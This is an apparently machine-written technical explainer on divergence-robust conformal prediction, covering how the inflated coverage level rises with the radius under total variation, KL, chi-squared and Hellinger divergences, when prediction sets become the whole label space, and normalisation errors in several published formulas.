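# Set size and trivial prediction sets in divergence-robust conformal prediction

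## Split conformal prediction and robustness over a divergence ball

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance. The set is a list of labels for a classifier and usually an interval for a model that predicts a number. The rate is called the target coverage and written 1−α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. The method is attractive because its guarantee holds for any model, however complex or inaccurate, and assumes very little about the data. It does require future data to resemble the data used to set the threshold for including answers, and in practice they often don't.

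A robust version of the method relaxes that requirement. The user chooses a distance, and the prediction sets keep their coverage for every distribution of future data within that distance of the old data's distribution. The sets grow with the distance, and past some point they may contain every possible answer, which makes them valid but useless. How soon that happens depends on the distance chosen, the amount of data and the model's scores. To see why, we first need the ordinary method.

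### The ordinary method

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces split conformal prediction to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors. The method splits the data into a part used to train the model and a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training.

The user next chooses a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when a label fits an input worse according to the model. For regression, a common choice is the absolute error |y − prediction|. For classification, one option is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. Any score gives valid coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice the most important decision in the procedure, because a poor score produces needlessly large sets.

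Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog, fox and wolf, and there are 19 calibration photographs. Score each one using its true label, and sort:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82, 0.91

The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 0.82. For a new photograph, the model assigns probability 0.55 to dog, 0.25 to wolf, 0.15 to fox and 0.05 to cat. The scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The prediction set keeps every label whose score is at most 0.82, so it contains dog and wolf.

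The correction uses n+1 instead of n because the new photograph's score for its true label is ranked together with the 19 old scores. If nothing distinguishes the new photograph from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has rank 18 or lower with probability 18/20 = 90%. With 20 calibration points, the plain 90% quantile would again be the 18th score, but the chance of the new score being at or below it would be only 18/21, or about 86%. The correction raises the threshold to the 19th score and the chance to 19/21, just over 90%.

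The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n+1 data points stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Under exchangeability, coverage is at least 1−α for any n, any model and any score. Ai and Ren (2024) note in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that when scores have no ties, coverage exceeds this target by at most 1/n.

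The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and inputs, so it is not guaranteed for photographs of foxes or photographs taken at night. A method can reach its target by covering easy inputs nearly always and hard ones much less often, in which case coverage falls if hard inputs become more common.

Split conformal prediction returns the whole label space when the required rank exceeds the number of calibration points. With eight points and α = 0.1, for example, the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is set to infinity by convention. Coverage then holds trivially, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out. This is a minor problem for the ordinary method, which needs only nine points for a 90% target, but it happens much more often in robust calibration, which requires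 higher ranks.

### Why the guarantee fails under shift

If 10% of photographs like those in the calibration set score above the threshold, and the classifier is deployed where these hard photographs are twice as common, the miss rate rises to 20% with the same model and threshold. The coverage argument depends on a new score being equally likely to land at each rank, but high ranks are now more likely.

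Measured drops in coverage can be large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that the ordinary method's mean coverage in image-classification tests fell from 0.87 under the mildest Gaussian noise to 0.50 under the most severe. Coverage can also fall short without deliberate corruption. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) measured 88% coverage against a 95% target on a CIFAR-10 test set that other researchers had rebuilt by carefully following the original procedure.

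Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the test distribution lies within total variation ρ of the calibration distribution, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label therefore falls by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this result, in which the guarantee weakens from 1−α to 1−α−ρ. A user concerned about a shift of size ρ could compensate by raising the target coverage to 1−α+ρ. Robust conformal prediction generalises this idea to other measures of distance, where the right amount to add is less obvious.

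### Divergences and balls

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their likelihood ratio. Write P₀ for the calibration distribution and P for the test distribution. For each outcome let t be its probability under P divided by its probability under P₀, so t = 2 marks an outcome twice as common after the shift as before. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of f(t) over the calibration distribution:

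D_f(P‖P₀) = E_{P₀}[ f(dP/dP₀) ]

If the distributions agree, t is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Convexity keeps it from going below zero. Different choices of f penalise different kinds of change, and four of them cover most of the literature. For the shift just described, t equals 2 on the 10% of photographs above the threshold and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 on the rest, which gives these values:

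| Divergence | f(t) | Value when the miss rate goes from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.100 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t ln t | 0.044 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.111 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 0.020 |

The same shift can have a different size under total variation, squared Hellinger, KL and chi-squared. A radius of 0.05 is therefore meaningless unless the divergence is specified, and a large radius under one divergence may be a modest shift under another. Total variation never exceeds 1, and squared Hellinger, defined without the factor of 1/2, never exceeds 2. KL and chi-squared have no upper limit, and both are infinite if any outcomes with positive probability under the test distribution have zero probability under the calibration distribution.

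The values above measure the divergence of the test distribution from the calibration distribution, with the test probability in the numerator of the ratio. Swapping the two distributions lowers the KL divergence from 0.044 to 0.037.

The divergence ball of radius ρ contains every distribution P with D_f(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ. Robust conformal prediction seeks a single threshold that gives prediction sets coverage of at least 1−α for every distribution in the ball, so the user needs to know only that the test distribution lies in the ball.

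The ball can be drawn around the distribution of scores instead of the distribution of inputs and labels. Computing a score from an input and a label cannot add information, so the divergence between score distributions is never larger than the divergence between the original distributions (the data processing inequality). Protecting against all score distributions within ρ therefore protects against all input–label distributions within ρ. It also protects against some larger input–label shifts, such as a change of background that alters every pixel of every photograph but leaves the scores unchanged.

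### The inflated level

The best threshold for the ball is the largest 1−α quantile of any distribution in it. Cauchois and colleagues (2024) proved that this worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile of the calibration distribution at a higher level β, so finding it does not require a search over the infinitely many distributions in the ball. The level β depends only on f, ρ and α, not on the model, the number of labels or the shape of the score distribution.

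Coverage involves only two outcomes, since a score either exceeds the threshold or does not. For a fixed threshold, let β be the probability under the calibration distribution that a score falls at or below it. An adversary tries to lower this probability to 1−α with as little divergence as possible. Only the total probability above the threshold affects coverage, not how it is distributed there. Because f is convex, the adversary can minimize the divergence by rescaling the calibration distribution by one constant factor above the threshold and another at or below it.

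An adversary can raise the miss rate from 10% to 20% by doubling the probability of the top 10% of scores evenly, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.111. Tripling the probability of the top 5% and leaving the next 5% unchanged also gives a 20% miss rate, but the divergence is 0.211. Cauchois and colleagues prove the general case by taking any shifted distribution and redistributing its probability on each side of the threshold in proportion to the calibration distribution. This keeps coverage the same and does not increase the divergence. The even spread is not always strictly better, since the two shifts above have the same total variation divergence.

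So the adversary's best move multiplies all probabilities below the threshold by one constant, (1−α)/β, and all those above it by another, α/(1−β). The divergence of that move is a sum of two terms, and β is the level at which it uses up the whole radius:

β f( (1−α)/β ) + (1−β) f( α/(1−β) ) = ρ

The equation generally has one root below 1−α and one above it, and the inflated level is the upper root. For some divergences, the equation has no upper root below one once ρ is large enough, and the level is then one. In every case, binary search finds β in negligible time.

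The simplest case is total variation, where the left-hand side reduces to β − (1−α). This gives β = 1−α+ρ, so the rule of raising the target coverage by ρ is a special case. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation in the other direction, showing that coverage of β under the calibration distribution guarantees coverage of at least max(β − ρ, 0) under shift.

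For chi-squared divergence, the left-hand side becomes (β − (1−α))² / (β(1−β)). With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the upper root is β = 0.949, so 1−β, the share of calibration-distribution scores above the robust threshold, is about 5.1%, compared with 10% for the ordinary method. The least favourable distribution, the one in the ball with the lowest coverage, multiplies the weight of those scores by 0.1/0.051, or roughly two, and brings coverage down to exactly 90%.

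Sets built at level 0.949 cover about 95% of the time on data from the same distribution as the calibration data. The method uses this raised level whether or not the distribution shifts, so the sets overcover when there is no shift.

The guarantee also depends on the radius. If the true shift exceeds ρ, coverage can fall below the target, though gradually. For example, a threshold built for total variation 0.04 at a 90% target sits at level 0.94, so a shift of 0.07 leaves coverage of at least 0.87, apart from a small-sample term. Choosing ρ is the difficult part. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from variation within the calibration data and describe the method as heuristic. Rahaman and colleagues note that one cannot know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and that ρ could serve as a tuning parameter.

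Ai and Ren object that a ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels treats all shifts alike. Unlabelled test data are enough to estimate a change in the inputs, but detecting a change in how labels depend on inputs requires new labels. They therefore correct for the input shift by reweighting the calibration points and use the divergence ball only for the change in how labels depend on inputs. The formula for the inflated level is the same, so a given ρ raises the level as much as before, but ρ has to cover only this second change. The method helps when the input shift can be estimated, which can be difficult with images or text.

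Robustness to an f-divergence changes the threshold only by raising the level, through β. Methods based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move rather than how much of it changes, instead add a margin to the threshold itself. Methods based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Rahaman and colleagues compare with the f-divergence approach, raise the level to guard against a small fraction of arbitrary outliers and add a fixed margin to guard against small movements of every score.

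### Radii that differ by a factor of two

The normalisation of a given divergence varies between papers, and sometimes within one, so using a radius from one paper in a formula from another is likely to give the wrong level.

Chi-squared is the case most likely to cause trouble. For f(t) = (t−1)², Cauchois and colleagues give the guaranteed coverage as β − √(2ρβ(1−β)), but solving the two-outcome equation with that f gives β − √(ρβ(1−β)). Their formula is correct for f(t) = ½(t−1)², which they call chi-squared a little earlier in the same paper. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the formula without the 2 gives β = 0.949, a miss rate of 5.1%, and the formula with it gives β = 0.961, a miss rate of 3.9%. For f(t) = (t−1)², a set calibrated at 0.961 is safe but larger than it needs to be. Using the formula without the 2 for f(t) = ½(t−1)² is worse, because it gives the user less protection than the stated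 radius implies.

Total variation has the same problem. Cauchois and colleagues use f(t) = |t−1|, so their radius is twice the total variation distance and their level is 1−α+ρ/2. Ai and Ren include a ½ in their definition but state that their guarantee holds when α ≥ ρ/2, which is the condition for the version without the ½. With the ½, it should be α ≥ ρ. Some texts put a ½ in front of squared Hellinger distance so that its maximum is 1, and others report the square root. KL depends on the base of the logarithm, and a radius in bits is about 1.44 times the same radius in nats.

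All radii below follow the conventions in the table above. The generators are ½|t−1| for total variation, (t−1)² for chi-squared, and (√t−1)² for squared Hellinger, and KL uses natural logarithms. Each radius bounds the divergence of the test distribution from the calibration distribution.

The August 2020 text of *Robust Validation* allows only functions f that grow faster than linearly, which includes KL and chi-squared but excludes total variation and Hellinger. The later text covers all four. The restriction was useful because, under total variation and Hellinger, a test distribution can stay inside the ball while placing some probability on scores higher than any the calibration distribution produces, and no finite threshold protects against those scores.

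### What the higher level costs

With a finite calibration set, the robust threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)β⌉, the same correction as before with β in place of 1−α. In the earlier example with the fox and the wolf, a total variation radius of 0.04 gives an inflated level β of 0.94. The rank is then ⌈20 × 0.94⌉ = 19, and the threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.91. Fox has a score of 0.85, so the set is now dog, wolf and fox. If the radius is 0.06, the level is 0.96 and the rank is 20, but there are only 19 calibration scores. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the set contains all four labels, including cat, for this photograph and every other.

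Divergence-robust calibration has two drawbacks, larger sets and trivial sets. Larger sets can still be informative. A set containing three of four labels is only weakly informative, but it rules one out. How much the sets grow depends on the scores near the top of the distribution, so the same β can add one label for a good classifier and hundreds for a poor one. Outside classification, Rahaman and colleagues use robust prediction regions to steer a simulated vehicle around moving obstacles, and they warn that an excessive correction makes the regions, and therefore the driving, too conservative. A trivial set rules out nothing, and sets can become trivial abruptly as the radius increases, as they did here between 0.04 and 0.06.

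## How fast the inflated level approaches one as the radius grows

The inflated level β equals 1−α when the radius is zero and rises towards one as the radius grows. Under most divergences it rises steeply at first, then at a rate that depends on how heavily the divergence penalises large likelihood ratios. With a 90% target, a radius of 1 gives a level of 99.15% under chi-squared and 99.9998% under KL. About 1 score in 118 from the calibration distribution lies above the chi-squared threshold, compared with about 1 in 570,000 for the KL threshold.

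For that reason it helps to follow the remaining miss rate 1−β, written m from here on. In terms of m, the two-outcome equation is

(1−m) f( (1−α)/(1−m) ) + m f( α/m ) = ρ

Operations researchers solved this equation before it appeared in conformal prediction. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, studied chance constraints, which require a plan to succeed with probability at least 1−α. For example, a portfolio might have to meet its return target 90% of the time. They proved that protecting the plan against every distribution in a divergence ball amounts to an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller permitted failure rate. This rate is m, which they call the perturbed risk level. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, also credits Hu and co-authors with the result. Formulas below that come from this literature are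 cited, and the others follow from the equation by the algebra shown.

### The level at three radii

Under chi-squared the equation is quadratic in m, and its solution is

β = [ 2(1−α) + ρ + √(ρ² + 4ρα(1−α)) ] / ( 2(1+ρ) )

Jiang and Guan give the same result as a formula for m. For KL the equation becomes

(1−α) ln( (1−α)/β ) + α ln( α/m ) = ρ

They found no closed form for this one and solve it by bisection (binary search).

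Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, tabulate the level for KL, total variation, chi-squared and squared Hellinger. They need it for planning problems in which the rewards are random and their distribution is only partly known. Their Hellinger expression is long, but the two-outcome equation also has a shorter solution:

m = sin²( arcsin √α − arccos(1 − ρ/2) )

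Both versions hold only until the level reaches one, which at α = 0.1 happens at a radius of about 0.103. Past that point the tabulated expression decreases. The table permits radii up to about 0.59, but at a radius of 0.2 the expression already gives 98.3% when the correct level is one. Code that uses the formula should therefore set the level to one for every radius past the point where it first reaches one.

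At α = 0.1 the four divergences give these levels:

| Radius ρ | Chi-squared | KL | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 99.998% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.15% | 99.9998% | 100% | 100% |

The same radius allows different shifts under different divergences, so comparing entries across a row of this table does not rank the divergences. Suppose the test data come from one part of the calibration distribution, as when a classifier is tested only on night-time photographs. If that part makes up a share s of the whole, the chi-squared divergence is 1/s − 1, KL is ln(1/s), squared Hellinger is 2 − 2√s and total variation is 1 − s. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 therefore contains shifts to any part that makes up at least 50% of the calibration distribution. The minimum share is 37% for KL and 25% for squared Hellinger.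 A total variation ball of radius 1 contains every distribution, so its entry is 100%.

### Small radii

Suppose f is twice differentiable at 1, as it is for KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger. Write δ for the rise in the level, β − (1−α). The adversary then multiplies probabilities below the threshold by 1 − δ/β and those above it by 1 + δ/m. Expanding f around 1 gives a first-order term of −f′(1)δ from below the threshold and +f′(1)δ from above it, and the two cancel. The second-order terms add up to f″(1)δ²/(2βm). For a small rise, βm is close to α(1−α), so

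β − (1−α) ≈ √( 2ρα(1−α) / f″(1) )

The second derivative f″(1) is 2 for chi-squared, 1 for KL and ½ for squared Hellinger. At α = 0.1 the level therefore rises by about 0.30√ρ, 0.42√ρ and 0.60√ρ respectively.

Because of the square root, the level rises fastest when the radius is small. Under chi-squared, going from no protection to a radius of 0.001 raises the level from 90% to 90.9%, and the next 0.001 adds only 0.35 points. This happens because f is flat near 1, so a small change δ in the miss rate uses divergence proportional to δ², and even a tiny radius permits a noticeable change. For total variation, f(t) = ½|t−1| has a corner at 1, so the divergence used is proportional to δ. The level is then β = 1−α+ρ, which rises linearly with the radius until it reaches one.

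For KL, Jiang and Guan's results also contain the exact slope at every radius:

dβ/dρ = β(1−β) / ( β − (1−α) )

The denominator is zero at ρ = 0, so the curve is vertical there. At α = 0.1, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 1.2 points to the level, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.11 adds only about 0.2 points. Once β is close to one, the denominator is close to α and the slope is close to m/α, so m shrinks by a nearly constant factor for each fixed step in radius.

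The square-root formula is useful for rough estimates at small radii. At ρ = 0.01 it gives 93.0%, 94.2% and 96.0% for chi-squared, KL and squared Hellinger, where the exact levels are 92.6%, 93.7% and 95.2%. It overestimates all three, so its errors are conservative. At ρ = 0.1 it fails, putting the KL level above 103%. The formula works only while the rise in level is small compared with α, so a higher target coverage reduces the range of radii where it can be used.

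When the radius comes from data, a standard method is to choose a ball around the empirical distribution large enough to contain the true one at a chosen confidence. Jiang and Guan use this method, and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) also gives it. For data in a fixed number of categories, the radius is f″(1)·q/(2N), where N is the sample size and q is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. Substituting this radius into the square-root formula cancels f″(1), so the rise is about √(α(1−α)q/N) under every smooth divergence.

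With 30 categories and 95% confidence, q is 42.6. For 2,000 samples and α = 0.1, solving the equations exactly gives a level of 93.6% under chi-squared and 93.8% under KL. For 400 samples the levels are 96.2% and 97.0%, so the two divergences agree less closely as the radius grows. Such a radius covers only the error from estimating a distribution from a finite sample. Split conformal prediction already handles that error through the n+1 correction, so a user who wants protection against an actual change in the data needs a radius chosen for that purpose.

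### Large radii

When the radius is large, m is close to zero and the part of the equation below the threshold settles at f(1−α), a constant. The part above the threshold must account for the rest:

m f( α/m ) ≈ ρ − f(1−α)

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) use the same balance in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* to study how badly a model can underestimate rare events such as very large insurance claims. Their result covers any f that grows faster than linearly and meets mild regularity conditions. If f grows only linearly, the worst-case probability of an event does not fall to zero as the event becomes rarer under the reference model. Total variation and squared Hellinger grow linearly, which is why their inflated levels reach one at a finite radius.

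For chi-squared, f(α/m) is roughly (α/m)², and the balance gives

m ≈ α²/ρ

For a large radius ρ, the remaining miss rate is about α²/ρ, so doubling the radius roughly halves it. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 10, the approximation gives 0.100% and the exact value is 0.098%. At ρ = 1, it gives 1% and the exact value is 0.85%. Because the approximation overstates the miss rate, a level computed from it is too low to provide the guarantee. The closed form is just as easy to use and avoids this error.

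For KL, f(α/m) is (α/m) ln(α/m), so m f(α/m) is simply α ln(α/m). Setting this equal to ρ − (1−α) ln(1−α) and solving for m gives

m ≈ exp( −(ρ + H(α)) / α )

where H(α) = −α ln α − (1−α) ln(1−α) is the binary entropy in nats, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability α. At α = 0.1 it equals 0.325. The formula gives 1.4% at ρ = 0.1, against an exact 1.7%, and at ρ = 1 it is correct to several digits. It always understates m slightly, so a level computed from it is safe.

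The two rates differ because the divergences grow at different rates as the likelihood ratio increases. At a radius of 1 and α = 0.1, the adversary's likelihood ratio above the threshold, α/m, is about 12 under chi-squared and about 57,000 under KL. Chi-squared divergence is roughly α times this ratio, so a tenfold increase in the ratio requires about ten times the radius. KL divergence grows as α times the logarithm of the ratio, so each further tenfold increase, which divides the remaining miss rate by ten, adds only α ln 10 to the radius, or 0.23 at α = 0.1.

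Other power divergences show that the rate follows from the growth of f. Take f(t) = (t^k − 1)/(k−1) for an order k above 1, a family that contains chi-squared at k = 2 and approaches KL as k falls to 1. The balance gives

m ≈ ( α^k / ((k−1)ρ) )^(1/(k−1))

so the remaining miss rate decays like ρ^(−1/(k−1)). Making a large radius ten times larger divides m by 100 at k = 1.5, by 10 at k = 2 and by about 3.2 at k = 3. A higher order punishes large ratios more severely, which limits what the adversary can do to the rarest scores and slows the approach to one.

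### A cap on the likelihood ratio

The extreme version of that idea forbids large ratios altogether. Suppose no outcome becomes more than Γ times as common after the shift. The miss rate under the shifted distribution is then at most Γm, and keeping it at or below α requires

1 − β = m = α/Γ

The cap is the case of the two-outcome equation in which the convex function f is zero up to Γ and infinite beyond it. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) trace the formula to earlier work on chance constraints and name the underlying distance the relative variation distance. At α = 0.1, the level is 95% for a cap of 2, 99% for a cap of 10 and 99.9% for a cap of 100, and it stays below one for every finite cap.

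Some models of hidden confounding in medical and social data also require that every outcome stay at least 1/Γ times as common as before. This condition has no effect when α is at most one half, because the worst shift under the cap already satisfies it.

Ordinary shifts can violate any finite cap on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the calibration scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the test scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, Heinlein and colleagues' formula for normal distributions gives a cap of about 1.8. If the standard deviation stays at 1 and only the mean moves to 0.5, the ratio grows without limit in the upper tail, so no finite Γ exists, even though the KL divergence is only 0.125. Ai and Ren note that a bound on every individual ratio can be too conservative when the ratio is large only on rare outcomes. A divergence can stay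 small despite a few extreme ratios because it averages over outcomes.

### Why a smaller α makes KL inflation so much steeper

The formulas so far hold α at 0.1, but many users want 95% or 99% coverage. The next table fixes the radius at 0.1 and shows the remaining miss rate m as the coverage target rises. The last column uses a cap of Γ = 2 for comparison.

| α | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | KL, ρ = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio at most 2 |
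|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.35% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.084% | 0.000017% | 0.5% |

When α, the permitted miss rate, drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the remaining miss rate falls by a factor of 10 under the cap, about 46 under chi-squared, and about 100,000 under KL.

The KL formula shows where this comes from. When α is small, H(α)/α is close to ln(1/α) + 1, so the share of the permitted misses that survives is

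m/α ≈ exp( −1 − ρ/α )

Under chi-squared, the share is about α/ρ once ρ is much larger than α. Under both divergences, the share depends on ρ/α, which appears in an exponent under KL. At a radius of 0.1, this ratio is 1 when α = 0.1 and 10 when α = 0.01. An adversary needs only 1% of the probability to break a 99% guarantee, and the KL divergence grows with the amount of probability moved. Multiplying the weight of the rarest scores by ten therefore requires a KL radius of 0.23 at a 90% target and 0.023 at a 99% target.

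The same arithmetic also gives the worst-case probability of a rare event. If an event has a probability of one in a million under the calibration distribution, its probability can rise to 0.03% in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 and to 1.2% in a KL ball of the same radius. A 99% guarantee over this KL ball must therefore account for events that the calibration data would almost never contain.

Heinlein and colleagues met this problem in control engineering, where a permitted failure rate of 1% is typical. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure of distance, they searched for the central normal distribution that could reach all 25 with the smallest radius, then computed the remaining miss rate at α = 0.01. The cap was 2.05 and left a miss rate of 0.49%. Chi-squared needed a radius of 0.36 and left 0.03%. Their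 table lists zero for KL, Hellinger and total variation. The zero for KL is due to rounding, since a radius of 0.19 leaves about 2 in 100 billion, which is no more useful in practice.

The experiment supports the pattern in the table above, but it makes the cap look better than it should. To keep the likelihood ratio finite, the search had to pick a central distribution with a standard deviation of 2.03, compared with 1.48 to 1.75 for the other measures. A wider centre has larger quantiles, so a lower level does not necessarily mean a lower threshold. In conformal prediction the calibration data fix the centre, so the user cannot widen it to make a cap finite.

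### Small errors in a level close to one

A steep approach to one also makes the guarantee sensitive to small errors in the level. For a fixed radius, let g(β) be the coverage that a threshold at level β guarantees across the ball. At α = 0.1 under KL, the slope of g at the inflated level is about 1.2 at a radius of 0.01, 2.7 at a radius of 0.1 and 5,100 at a radius of 1. Under chi-squared, the slopes at the same radii are 1.2, 1.8 and 6.4. At a KL radius of 1, a level that is too low by 10⁻⁶ reduces the guaranteed coverage by about 0.4 percentage points.

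A bisection search that stops at an accuracy of 0.0001 is precise enough for chi-squared at these radii but far too coarse for KL at a radius of 1, where m is below 0.000002. At α = 0.01 and the same KL radius, m is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and β rounds to one in double-precision arithmetic. Searching for the logarithm of m avoids both problems.

A steeper g also weakens guarantees that depend on estimated quantities. Ai and Ren's reweighting method usually has to estimate its weights, and their bound on the resulting loss of coverage is half the slope of g times the average error in the weights. With an average error of 0.02, the bound at α = 0.1 under KL is 1.2 percentage points at a radius of 0.01 and 2.7 points at 0.1. At a radius of 1 it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Cauchois and colleagues' small-sample correction contains the same slope divided by n+1, so a steeper curve needs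 more calibration data to keep the loss small.

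## When the robust set becomes the whole label space

A robust prediction set becomes trivial for one of two reasons. The divergence may allow a shift so severe that no finite threshold gives the target coverage, however much calibration data there is. Or the inflated level may be below one but too close to one for the number of calibration points, in which case more data helps. For the classifier with 19 calibration photographs, the 90% sets are trivial at a total variation radius of 0.06 because a level of 0.96 needs at least 24 points. At a radius of 0.11 they are trivial for any number of points, because no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage.

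### The critical radius

The first problem depends on how fast f grows. Let f′(∞) be the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity. The earlier definition of the divergence averaged f(t) over the calibration distribution, so it ignored outcomes that the calibration distribution never produces. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the general definition, which adds f′(∞) times the probability that the test distribution puts on those outcomes.

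In the two-outcome equation, let β rise towards one, so that m = 1−β falls to zero. The term below the threshold, β f((1−α)/β), tends to f(1−α). The term above it can be rewritten as

m f(α/m) = α · f(α/m) / (α/m)

Since α/m grows without limit, this tends to α f′(∞). The left-hand side of the equation increases with β above 1−α, so it can never exceed

ρ_c = f(1−α) + α f′(∞)

This is the critical radius. For a larger ρ the equation has no root below one, and the inflated level is one.

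The formula is also the divergence of a specific shift, which multiplies the calibration distribution by 1−α and moves the remaining probability α to scores above everything the calibration distribution can produce. The likelihood ratio is 1−α on the original outcomes, which contributes f(1−α), and the new outcomes contribute α f′(∞). Under this shift, a threshold at the top of the calibration distribution covers exactly 1−α of the test data. With any larger radius, a shift can move more than α of the probability to arbitrarily high new scores, so no finite threshold guarantees 1−α coverage.

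For total variation, f(0.9) = 0.05 and f′(∞) = ½, so the critical radius at α = 0.1 is 0.05 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.1. For squared Hellinger it is 0.0026 + 0.1, or about 0.103, the radius at which its level formula reached one. The next table adds two divergences that reverse the roles of the two distributions. Reverse KL is the KL divergence of the calibration distribution from the test distribution, with f(t) = −ln t. Neyman chi-squared reverses Pearson's in the same way, with f(t) = (t−1)²/t.

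| Divergence | Critical radius | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | α | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 − 2√(1−α) | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.0100 |
| Reverse KL | −ln(1−α) | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.0101 |
| Neyman chi-squared | α/(1−α) | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.0101 |

All four are close to α, so a user who wants 99% coverage under any of them must believe that the shift is smaller than about 0.01. A shift of that size allows about 1% of the test data to be unlike anything in the calibration distribution.

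The survey lists reverse KL as −ln t + t − 1, with limit f′(∞) = 1, whereas the limit for plain −ln t is 0. Adding c(t − 1) to f does not change the divergence between any two probability distributions. Both versions also give the same critical radius ρ_c, because the added term lowers f(1−α) by cα and raises α f′(∞) by the same amount.

### Divergences without a critical radius

KL and Pearson chi-squared have an infinite f′(∞), so the left-hand side of the two-outcome equation grows without limit as m falls to zero. It therefore reaches any finite ρ while m is still positive. The level stays below one at every finite radius because a test distribution that puts any probability on new outcomes is infinitely far away under these divergences, and the ball excludes it.

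The direction of the divergence therefore matters much more than the small difference between the two KL values for a doubled miss rate suggested. If 10% of the test data are unlike anything in the calibration distribution, the KL divergence of the test distribution from the calibration distribution is infinite, but the reverse divergence is 0.105. Swapping the two arguments in code turns a method whose level never reaches one into a method whose 90% sets are trivial for every radius above 0.105.

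The change from one kind of divergence to the other is gradual. The power family from the previous section, f(t) = (t^k − 1)/(k − 1), also works for orders k between 0 and 1, where its critical radius is

ρ_c = (1 − (1−α)^k) / (1 − k)

At α = 0.1, the critical radius is 0.103 for k = 0.5 (squared Hellinger), 0.90 for k = 0.9 and 9.9 for k = 0.99. As k approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL and the critical radius goes to infinity. A critical radius of 9.9 has little practical meaning, because the required quantile level becomes too high for a finite calibration set at a much smaller radius.

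Even a small ball can rule out every finite threshold and make the prediction set the whole label space. Birghila and colleagues work with radii between 0 and f(0) + f′(∞), because at the upper end the ball already contains every distribution that puts no probability on new outcomes. This upper end is 1 for total variation and 2 for squared Hellinger, about ten and twenty times their critical radii at α = 0.1. For reverse KL it is infinite, because removing an outcome entirely makes the divergence infinite, but adding new outcomes increases the divergence by little enough that the sets become trivial at a radius of 0.105.

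### The top of the distribution is not a safe threshold

Papers on robust conformal prediction handle the critical radius differently, and two contain errors that matter to anyone who copies a formula.

In 2020, Cauchois and colleagues restricted f in a way that amounts to requiring an infinite critical radius. This is stricter than necessary, because total variation can give nontrivial prediction sets at every radius below α.

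Ai and Ren instead allow any f and add the condition g(1) ≥ 1−α, where g(1) is the coverage guaranteed by a threshold at the top of the calibration distribution. The condition holds exactly when ρ is no larger than the critical radius. Their total variation version contains the factor-of-two error noted earlier, so it would allow a radius of 0.15 at α = 0.1, where such a threshold guarantees only 85% coverage. The error does not invalidate their prediction sets, because their construction returns an infinite interval whenever the level is one, but it would mislead someone who used the condition to justify a finite threshold.

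In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) treat the same case for a ball that allows small movements of every score and becomes a total variation ball when that allowance is zero. They state in Remark 3.3 that if the radius is at least α, the worst-case quantile equals the 100% quantile of the calibration distribution, which is finite if the scores are bounded.

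In the example in the same remark, the calibration scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the adversary moves the top share ρ of the probability to a single distant point. The 100% quantile of the calibration scores is 1, but the adversary can push the quantile of the shifted scores past any number by moving the point further out.

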